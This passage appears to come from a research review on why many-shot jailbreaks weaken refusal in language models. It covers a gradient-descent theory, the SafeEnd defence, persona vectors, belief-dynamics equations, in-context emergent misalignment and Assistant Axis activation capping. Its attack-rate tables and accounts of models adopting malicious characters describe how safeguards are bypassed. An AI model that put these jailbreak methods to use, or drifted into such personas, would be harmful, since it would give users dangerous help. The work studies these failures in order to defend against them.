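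Chen and colleagues assume that processing N demonstrations works like a gradient step and then calculate the resulting shift. Because of that assumption, their result does not prove, as they claim, that demonstrations move the state in the direction of fine-tuning. The weight formula does not justify the assumption either, because it contains no loss and no desired answer, and its steps correspond to tokens instead of question-and-answer pairs.

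The formula is also a first-order approximation, so it extends the current slope in a straight line. Suppose a state z depends on one parameter as z = θ². At θ = 3, the slope is 6. If θ falls by 0.1, the approximation predicts that z falls by 0.6, and it actually falls by 0.59. If θ falls by 1, the predicted fall is 6 and the actual fall is 5. Chen and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the steps are small enough for the error not to matter, but the drift they want to explain is large enough to move the state from one region to another.

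### Why more demonstrations should have more effect

Another problem with the formula is that it divides by N, so it predicts no more drift after 16 similar demonstrations than after one. If each demonstration would push the state by 0.5 units on its own, the average push from 16 would still be 0.5 units, while the sum would be 8. Chen and colleagues add the pushes in their equation for explicit fine-tuning but average them in their equation for the state.

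They need another assumption to predict the drift in their own plot. They could assume that the learning rate grows in proportion to N, or that each demonstration produces a full step of its own, as the token-by-token version of the weight formula would allow. Dherin and colleagues find that the contributions add up with no division by N in the special case of attention without softmax.

Real chat models mostly use softmax, though, which suggests a simpler source of growth. If a head gives the request an unnormalised weight of 4 and each demonstration a weight of 1, a single demonstration gets 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent, of the attention. Together, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations get 33, 50, 67 and 80 per cent. The effect keeps growing, but each new demonstration adds less than the last.

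This pattern agrees with the regression experiments by Dherin and colleagues, in which each additional piece of context changed the implied weights less, until the changes approached zero. It is also broadly consistent with the power law in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, where the hundredth demonstration matters much less than the first few. If so, the drift grows because the demonstrations take attention away from the request, and fine-tuning is not needed to explain it. This is only a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues did not report attention shares. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues propose a rival theory in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which also explains the drift without fine-tuning but treats demonstrations as accumulating evidence about how the model should behave.

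### Objections to the comparison with gradient descent

Other researchers doubt that in-context learning in real language models has much to do with gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that even if a transformer can imitate gradient descent, ordinary training may not lead it to do so. Chen and colleagues cite this paper in support of their theory, although it concludes that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

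Part of the objection is that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues requires some weight matrices to consist almost entirely of zeros. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99 per cent of their entries would have to be zero, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer values near zero in the real model. The construction also builds the factor η ÷ N, where N is the number of examples, into the layer's weights. Those weights are fixed before anyone writes a prompt, so it is unclear how the model could adjust them to N.

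Shen and colleagues then compared the two kinds of learning directly by giving LLaMA 7B up to eight examples of tasks such as sorting news by topic, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. When the examples were in the prompt, their order changed the model's output probabilities considerably, and by more than it did under versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. The model's most probable next tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

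In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined Dai and colleagues' evidence on GPT models. They measured how closely the change in attention output caused by examples in a prompt matched the change caused by fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Across five tasks, a trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17, while an untrained model, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The trained model did better on three of the five tasks on a second measure, which compared changes in attention scores.

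Deutch and colleagues also found that information flows differently in gradient descent and in-context learning. Gradient descent updates each layer using information from all the layers after it, but when a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A version of gradient descent with the same limit matched in-context learning better, raising the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They acknowledge that some looser correspondence may exist.

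These tests used older models, few examples and harmless classification tasks, so they do not rule out that hundreds of harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the demonstrations and check whether this moves the request's state in the same direction as putting them in the prompt.

### A single refusal after the request

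Instead, they tested the theory with a defence. They reasoned that if harmful demonstrations push the state towards compliance, an example of refusal should push it back. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the harmful request, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. For comparison, they tested an older defence that inserts ten examples of refusal into the prompt.

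The table gives attack success rates for many-shot jailbreaking on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

| Model | HarmBench: no defence / ten refusals / SafeEnd | AdvBench: no defence / ten refusals / SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 / 55.0 / 4.2% | 74.8 / 65.0 / 4.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 / 34.0 / 3.5% | 43.5 / 37.0 / 3.8% |
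| GPT-4o | 10.2 / 9.7 / 4.5% | 10.1 / 9.6 / 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 / 9.8 / 4.2% | 10.2 / 9.7 / 4.0% |

One refusal after the request was far more effective than ten elsewhere, and it remained so as the number of harmful demonstrations grew. With 32 to 256 demonstrations, the attack success rate against Llama with SafeEnd never exceeded 4.2 per cent.

The theory does not easily explain why one refusal should outweigh so many harmful examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that an explicit refusal produces an unusually large gradient because safety training has taught the model to respond in much the same way to many different harmful requests. They did not measure these gradients, and a large gradient should help wherever the refusal appears. In Llama, however, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 58.0 per cent with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5 per cent with the same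 refusal in the middle of the demonstrations, and 4.2 per cent with it at the end. Gradient descent on a batch would treat all three positions alike. Gradient descent on one example at a time could give the last example more influence, but the paper does not calculate whether the difference would be this large.

The result with the refusal example at the end of the prompt also conflicts with the paper's description of the repair, in which the example returns the representation of the request to the safe region. Attention in these models is causal, meaning each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a refusal example placed after the request cannot change the states at the request's own tokens.

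The effect must therefore arise at positions that can draw on both the request and the refusal. These are the tokens of the refusal example and those that follow it, including the position where the answer begins. The equation for the combined shift makes sense only if it describes the state at the position where the answer begins, but the drift plot shows a different position. Chen and colleagues did not record internal states with SafeEnd in place, so there is no evidence that it reverses the drift.

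The comparison of positions suggests that a refusal example can restore refusal even while the states at the request's own tokens stay where the harmful demonstrations left them. An example placed before the request can change those states, because attention can carry information forward from it. Yet refusal examples helped least there and most after the request, where they could not change those states. Distance may explain part of this difference, since an example at the start is far from the answer.

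A simpler explanation is that the model continues the most recent pattern in its context, and SafeEnd makes that pattern a refusal. This would also explain why SafeEnd worked against attacks that the theory does not cover. Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that lead a model towards harm over several turns of conversation, without a long list of demonstrations. SafeEnd cut the success rate of both attacks to zero in all four models and on both sets of requests, including one case where GPT-4o's rate had been 100 per cent.

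SafeEnd also means that the harmful request is no longer the latest message. The model might repeat the refusal or respond to something else, and the classifier would count either as safe. SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary prompts. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent, and its refusals of safe requests that sound harmful rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent. But these prompts did not contain harmful demonstrations. A more informative test would use many harmful demonstrations, then a harmless request, then the refusal example. If the model answered the request, that would show that SafeEnd does more than make it refuse everything. Replacing the refusal example with a harmless exchange after a harmful request would show how much of the effect comes from moving the request away from the end.

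### The missing measurement

Measuring the refusal component where the answer begins would gauge movement away from refusal more directly than locating the state on a two-dimensional map. Few published studies have measured how this component changes with the number of demonstrations. The closest results compare kinds of attack instead.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the model's internal state at the last token of jailbreak prompts and found that its cosine similarity to the refusal direction fell markedly. Cosine similarity is the state's component along the refusal direction divided by the state's length. A component of 4 gives 0.8 in a state of length 5, but only 0.4 in a state of length 10. A fall can mean that the refusal component has shrunk or that other parts of the state have grown, and a long context could plausibly cause either.

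*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar measurements for a version of Llama 3 8B further trained to refuse along several directions. Jailbreak prompts reduced the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and five of these directions by 10 to 58 per cent, depending on the attack. Machine-optimised text appended to the request lowered all five similarities by 10 to 15 per cent, while two methods that automatically search for persuasive prompts lowered two of them by 53 to 58 per cent and the other three by 25 to 45 per cent. Measuring only one refusal component could therefore understate or overstate the effect of demonstrations on a model like this one.

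Existing methods could settle the question. Researchers could measure the refusal component and the length of the state vector after 1 to 256 harmful demonstrations, and after equally long harmless ones. They could then add back exactly what the harmful demonstrations had removed and test whether the model refuses again.

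## Do demonstrations change which character the model plays?

Harmful demonstrations could weaken refusal by changing which character the model plays. Language models learn by predicting text from many kinds of speaker, and a good prediction depends on who is speaking. A forum post that opens with insults will probably continue differently from one that opens with an apology. On this view, the careful assistant is one of many characters a model can produce, and chat training makes it the default. A long run of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions is then evidence that the assistant is a different character, one who complies or means harm, and the model writes the next answer to match.

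The model might instead be copying a pattern, answering the harmful request only because every earlier question in the context received an answer. If so, its behaviour should change mainly on questions like those in the demonstrations, whereas a model that has taken on a malicious character should also give malicious answers about unrelated things.

### Characters that survive chat training

A context can bring out a malicious character only if the model can still produce one after chat training. Researchers look for such characters with persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that track a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used part of their procedure to build vectors for 240 traits.

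The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then its opposite. A second model scores the responses, and the researchers keep only the coherent ones that show what the prompt asked for. They then subtract one average state from the other, as with the refusal direction, but here they take the states from the answer's tokens.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to malice, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text before any chat training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they still pushed the finished chat model towards the trait. Chat training weakened malice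 and flattery, mainly at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but the vectors still worked afterwards. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

Chat training therefore seems to make a malicious character less likely without removing it. These experiments brought the character back by adding a vector to the model's internal state, so they don't show whether demonstrations can do the same.

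### Evidence that adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) expressed the idea as an equation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They describe the model as having a "belief" about which character it should continue as, by which they mean a probability, without implying awareness.

Suppose there are only two possibilities, a target character *c* and everything else, *c*′. The odds of *c* are its probability divided by the probability of *c*′. Bayes' rule gives the odds after some evidence:

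odds after = odds before × P(evidence if *c*) ÷ P(evidence if *c*′)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + log [P(evidence if *c*) ÷ P(evidence if *c*′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting point, which Bigelow and colleagues call *b*. It is negative for any character that chat training has made unlikely. The second term is the weight of the evidence from the context.

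If every demonstration fits *c* and conflicts with *c*′, and the model makes full use of each one, the evidence grows in proportion to N, the number of demonstrations. Real models learn less from later examples than from earlier ones, as the power law in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* describes. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the *n*th demonstration contributes A ÷ n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N demonstrations gives approximately

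γN^(1−α), where γ = A ÷ (1 − α)

With α at 0, every demonstration counts equally. The closer α is to 1, the faster the later ones lose their effect.

Steering enters as a third term. Suppose that some direction in the residual stream encodes the character, so that the log odds rise in a straight line as the state moves along it. Adding *m* times that direction then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, *a·m*, whatever the context contains. In effect, steering changes the starting point and demonstrations supply the evidence. The full equation is

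log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of the character is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds)). The character becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) ÷ γ]^(1 ÷ (1−α))

If b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and there is no steering, the log odds are −6 + 1.5√N, and the crossing point is (6 ÷ 1.5)² = 16 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Log odds | Probability of the character |
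|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.998 |

The log odds climb smoothly but more and more slowly, while the probability stays near zero, rises steeply and then levels off. The first demonstration adds 1.5 to the log odds and less than one percentage point to the probability. The seventeenth adds only about 0.18 to the log odds but almost five points to the probability. After four demonstrations, the log odds would already be halfway to the crossing point, but a tester who counted harmful answers would see little change.

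A steering term of −3 lowers the starting point from −6 to −9 and moves the crossing from 16 demonstrations to (9 ÷ 1.5)² = 36. A term of +3 moves the crossing to 4. If safety training acts only on *b*, it can delay the change of character but cannot prevent it, which agrees with what Anil and colleagues found for ordinary safety training. For example, lowering *b* from −6 to −12 would move the crossing to 64.

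### Tests on five characters

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B with five characters that chat models normally avoid. One was psychopathic, one Machiavellian and one narcissistic. The other two were a moral nihilist and a person who believes that life has no meaning. Each character had a dataset of 1,000 questions about whether a given statement is something the model would say. The character would answer yes to half and no to the rest, so a model could not match the character by always answering yes.

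The team put up to 128 answered questions in the context, added a new question, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the character. They did this with 100 random sequences of examples at each length, and repeated it all at 29 steering strengths. They steered at layer 12, where the effect was clearest.

The equation has four adjustable numbers, *a*, *b*, γ and α. The team fitted them separately for each character, using averages over the 100 sequences. To test the equation, the team left out a few steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the missing results. Across the five characters, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. Predicted and actual crossing points correlated at 0.97.

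The equation also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 for the probabilities and 0.91 and 0.97 for the crossing points. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.98. That model took on the characters after only a few examples, so its greater size did not make it more resistant.

These fits are very good, but the test was easier than it may sound because the team held out steering strengths and never numbers of demonstrations. Every fit therefore used curves that ran from 0 to 128 demonstrations. A developer who wanted early warning would have to measure a model at, say, 8 demonstrations and predict where it will cross. The averages may also hide sharper changes in individual contexts. An average probability of 0.5 could mean that every sequence left the model undecided, or that half of the sequences changed its answer completely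 and the other half had no effect.

The questions are also very different from harmful requests, because the model only had to say yes or no and never had to choose between refusing and writing something dangerous. A model that endorses a narcissist's opinions might still decline to explain how to build a weapon. The central question in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) is whether a shift in character also switches refusal off.

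The equation predicted the effect of steering only at moderate strengths. Stronger steering pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no, even after many demonstrations. On some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the character non-linearly or not at all, or that their method may have failed to find the direction.

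### What a good fit leaves open

The equation describes the model's outputs but does not identify the attention heads or neurons that collect the evidence. Because demonstrations and steering add together in the log odds, Bigelow and colleagues conclude that both act on the same belief. But two influences could take separate routes through the model and still add together in the log odds.

In a side experiment, they recomputed the steering direction for psychopathy with examples already in the context. Its similarity to the original direction dropped abruptly once they added an example, and the new direction had a weaker effect when they scaled it to the original's length. This is a reason for caution, because the direction that separates the character from the default on a bare question apparently differs somewhat from the one that separates them after demonstrations.

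The equation also fits behaviour that has nothing to do with character. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model sentences about finance with scrambled labels, so that good news, for instance, was no longer labelled "positive", and the model had to learn the new labels from examples. The equation still fit, with a correlation of 0.96. It therefore seems to describe how a model comes to follow almost any consistent pattern, including one it merely copies. To tell a change of character from copying, researchers have to look inside the model or ask it about something else.

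### Reading the character before the answer

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of statements by one of three characters, followed by a cue for another statement. They recorded the model's internal state in layer 6 at the cue, before it had written anything.

They had already used separate statements to find a typical state for each character. They then expressed each new state as a mixture of the three, with weights that added up to one. With no statements in the context, each character had a weight of about one third. As the list grew to 128 statements, the right character's weight rose to 0.95 and the other two fell to almost zero. They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B.

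So information about the speaker builds up in the model before it answers, much as the belief equation predicts. Yan and colleagues checked whether the weights obeyed Bayes' rule in small transformers that they trained on artificial sequences, such as rolls of loaded dice. The weights stayed close to the correct probabilities, and overwriting them moved the models' predictions most of the way towards the expected values. The researchers could not check whether the weights in Llama obeyed Bayes' rule, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for real characters.

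They did no such intervention in Llama, so the weights there correlate with the character but may not cause anything. The mixture also has no term for the assistant, so it measures which of three characters the context most resembles but cannot show how far the model has moved from its default. The team did not separate character from subject matter either. People with different personalities talk about different things, so the internal state may partly track the topic.

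### Misaligned answers to unrelated questions

The other approach is to ask the model about something unrelated to the demonstrations. Researchers have already done this with fine-tuned models. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced the effect inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state down into features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had grown most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered the model with each. Ten strongly affected misalignment, and the strongest corresponded to a toxic character. Adding it made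 the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. A single character-like feature can therefore affect answers on many topics, at least when fine-tuning has changed the model's weights.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether examples in the context can do the same without changing the weights. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, and then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. They repeated this with ten sets of advice. When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, 30.6 per cent of the model's replies were misaligned after the financial advice and 32.3 per cent after the sports advice. When the same text appeared as documents to consult, the figures were 0.6 and 0.8 per cent. Removing every question that touched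 on money, danger, health or crime barely changed the result. After reckless financial advice, the model told a lonely emigrant to cut off all contact with friends and family, which is hard to explain as copying the financial tips.

The speaker view predicts this contrast between demonstrations and documents, because a document contains someone else's words and so provides little evidence about the character who will give the next answer. In a further comparison using one set of financial advice, question-and-answer pairs had no effect when labelled as bad examples, and almost none when labelled as reports about other people. With documents, an explicit instruction to continue in the same manner raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 68 per cent, while the same instruction with safe advice produced none. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction-following would also predict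 these last two results.

The effect varies greatly between models. After financial demonstrations, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9 per cent of the time and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6 per cent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each was tested on only 32 answers per condition, and a model with a true rate of several per cent could easily produce none in that many. A range of open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused to follow the reckless pattern or became incoherent.

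With financial advice, Gemini's rate of bad answers was about 40 per cent for two, four or eight examples, then fell to 27.4 per cent at 16 and 7.8 per cent at 64, as the model refused more often. The belief equation cannot produce such a fall, because its evidence term only grows. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples here, so the particular examples added at each step may have caused the fall. But Chen and colleagues also found a decline in their many-shot experiments, where the success rate of attacks on Llama peaked at 64 demonstrations. Perhaps a model can more easily recognise bad advice as harmful when there is a long run of it. If so, each demonstration is both evidence for a character and a reason to refuse, and the belief equation accounts only for the evidence.

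Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in the open model gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction that was strongly active only when the context both contained harmful advice and told the model to continue in that manner. The direction generalised from financial advice to sports. Subtracting it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3 per cent to between 12.5 and 18.8 per cent, but subtracting random directions gave rates between 6 and 22 per cent. Adding the direction did not produce misalignment, so neither test showed that it causes the effect.

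### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Every demonstration in that study contained bad advice, so the model may have copied a general habit of giving bad advice rather than a character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues removed this possibility in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by using true, harmless answers about details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, written in the first person without his name.

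After about ten such facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler. The change followed the S-shaped curve of the belief equation, with a crossing point near six facts. The model's answers to five unrelated questions got worse at the same time. A judge model scored their alignment from 0 to 100. According to the team's summary, the score fell from about 92 to 53, but elsewhere the team gives a score of 20 to 30 for 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90 per cent of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

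This is the clearest evidence that examples can change the character, because the context contained no harmful answers to copy. The failures also support this. Up to 90 examples from datasets about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names caused essentially no shift. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples change the character only if they point to one that is already well represented in the model's training data.

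A single context can support both the new character and the assistant. In another experiment, half of the examples were facts about Hitler inside special tags, and the other half were untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time, and stayed closer to the assistant on untagged ones. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. A single measurement of the model's character in a long context could therefore mislead, because the character depends on the form of the next question.

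None of this work measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. It is also unclear whether the model "becomes" the character in any deep sense or knowingly plays a part. Berczi and colleagues saw both kinds of response in early observations.

### Are demonstrations and fine-tuning the same kind of push?

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and demonstrations both add to the same log odds. Their proposal resembles the theory that demonstrations act as temporary fine-tuning, but they describe only the resulting character and make no claim about gradients.

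Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuning and demonstrations affected models differently. They tested four models on 2,000 ordinary user prompts, and a judge scored the answers for evil out of 100. The average score was 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code, 49.9 with a system prompt that told the models to be evil, and 17.5 after eight demonstrations of evil answers. The fine-tuned models tended to behave worst on prompts that produced internal states close to those produced by the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil. With demonstrations, the correlation was +0.43, so evil scores tended to rise with distance.

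Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to a general evil character. Their comparison is weaker evidence about demonstrations, because they seem to have measured every distance from the insecure code, even for models that had never seen that code and had instead read eight answers to open-ended questions. If a model drew narrowly on those eight answers, its behaviour could easily appear unrelated to the measured distance, or even related to it in the opposite direction.

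Berczi and colleagues tested their proposal by setting fine-tuning against context. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then filled its context with answers that an ordinary AI assistant would give. After two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment. After five passes they recovered only 14 per cent, which would be expected if the extra training had moved the starting point too far for the context to reverse. But in the models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight answers made the Hitler identity more likely, even though their content fitted an ordinary assistant. The team thinks the question-and-answer format triggered the fine-tuned behaviour before the content took effect. An equation that counts only how many examples fit a character would not predict this initial rise.

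## What changes inside the model over a long conversation?

Models can also leave their assistant character in conversations with no harmful demonstrations or instructions to play a part. *The Assistant Axis* recorded the internal states of three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, during hundreds of simulated conversations. The models stayed close to their usual state throughout conversations where the user wanted help with code, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems.

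This drift could explain why refusal weakens in long conversations only if it grows because the conversation gets longer and if it affects refusal. The evidence on both points is mixed.

### The Assistant Axis

The researchers started with 275 characters, including lawyers, gamers, ghosts and oracles. For each character, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. As with persona vectors, the researchers kept the answers that were in character and averaged the model's middle-layer states over their tokens. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself.

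Principal component analysis then found the direction along which the characters varied most, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. This direction arranged the characters in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was almost at one end of it, but much nearer the middle of the next nine directions.

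The Assistant Axis is a more direct version of the same idea:

**v** = average state as the default assistant − average state across the fully played characters

After **v** is scaled to length one, a state's position on the axis is **x** · **v**, the same calculation as for the refusal component. A high value means the state resembles the default assistant, while a low value means it resembles the other characters in general, without showing which one.

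Part of the axis seems to predate chat training. The team took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B without chat training, which only continue text. When steered towards the assistant end, these models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. The researchers infer that chat training built the assistant largely from helpful human characters already present in the model.

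### Is the cause length or topic?

In each conversation, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, so that the results would not depend on the habits of one simulated user. Each pair of models held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and the model under test had no system prompt.

The models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users. The number of turns alone cannot explain the difference, because the coding conversations could run just as long.

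The team then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis. They converted 15,000 messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and fitted a regression. The messages explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Technical and practical how-to questions and requests for edits kept the model near the assistant end. The model moved away from that end when users described emotional troubles, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed it to describe its own nature and experience.

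The researchers conclude that the latest message affects the model's position more than its previous position does. Their regression doesn't fully separate the two, because messages within one conversation tend to resemble each other. A formula that only distinguished coding conversations from therapy ones would already predict the position fairly well. The tenth message in a therapy conversation may also be more intimate than the first because of the nine before it, and the researchers acknowledge that users' messages depend on what came earlier. Sending an identical message early in one conversation and late in another would be a cleaner test.

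One of their case studies suggests that drift can reverse. The user first told Qwen to play a broker who trades on inside information, and its position on the axis fell. The user later asked practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the position rose back into the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it refused the next one, about obtaining a fake passport, in half of the attempts, even though the context was longer by then and still contained the instruction to play the broker.

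Conversations of 15 turns are short compared with the padded prompts in other experiments, some of which ran to 100,000 tokens or more. The axis results therefore do not rule out a separate effect of length in much longer contexts.

### From drift to harmful answers

The researchers built two-turn conversations to test whether a model away from the assistant end is more dangerous. The first turn combined one of the 275 characters with one of ten harmless questions. The second asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed. They paired every first turn with every harmful question, which produced 1.21 million combinations.

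The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more harmful answers followed. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed first replies near the assistant end. Further away, they depended heavily on which character the model was playing. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

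Distance from the assistant therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain. Even this may not be caused by the position itself, because the instruction to play the character was still in the context when the model received the harmful question. That instruction could have lowered the first reply's position and, independently, made the second reply harmful.

An intervention called activation capping provides better evidence. It sets a floor τ on the axis and raises any state that falls below it:

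**x**′ = **x** − **v** × min(**x** · **v** − τ, 0)

Suppose the floor is 4. If a state's component is 1.5, the minimum is −2.5, so the formula adds 2.5 times **v** and raises the component to 4. If the component is 6, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't change. Capping adds only what a state needs to reach the floor, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to every state.

The team capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the model. They set the floor near the default assistant's average position. This is fairly strict, since capping would also shift ordinary answers that happen to fall below average.

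They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of these prompts, against 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the question alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. The main results also lack a comparison with a random direction, which would show whether the effect was specific to the assistant direction.

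These were single prompts. For long conversations, the evidence is a few replays in which the researchers sent the same user messages again with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama over many turns and eventually wrote of leaving the world behind. Llama's position on the axis had slowly fallen, and Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, it recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. These replays show that keeping the position from falling can change how a conversation ends, but they don't show how often it would.

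When the team steered models towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model answered the question harmlessly. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested a boycott instead of vandalism. So the axis may influence what kind of answer a model gives more than whether it refuses.

### Can a change of character switch off refusal?

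*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* directly tested the connection between persona and refusal. The researchers derived a "compliant persona" direction for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, added it at layer 20 and gave the models 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction or removing the compliant direction at a chosen layer.

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
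|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| The same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| The same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| The same, with compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| The same, with compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
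| The same, with compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| The same, with compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| The same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The researchers conclude that the model still produces a signal to refuse, but that the compliant character keeps this signal from affecting the answer. They place the blockage in the late layers because adding the refusal direction helped there but not at layer 14.

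However, the design of the experiment explains much of this pattern. The steering was added at layer 20, so it could only affect the model from that layer onward. Removing the compliant direction at layer 18 failed because the steering had not yet happened. Removing it at layer 20 took out what the researchers had just added, so the near-complete recovery there was to be expected.

At layer 22, two layers after the steering, removing the compliant direction still restored most of the refusals Llama had lost, while removing a random direction restored none. At layer 24, removing the compliant direction restored about half of the lost refusals in Llama and less than a fifth in Qwen. By then, much of the effect had apparently passed into other parts of the model's internal state.

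A low refusal rate also did not mean that the models complied. In Llama, 42.2 per cent of the steered outputs were judged harmful, and another 56.2 per cent were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. The measurements disagreed most when the researchers added the refusal direction at layer 14. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.1 per cent of Llama's outputs unsafe, but a judge that looked for usable harmful information found almost none. The steered models answered 50 harmless questions coherently and without refusing, even when the researchers added the refusal direction at the late layers, so the restored refusals did not come from a general tendency to refuse.

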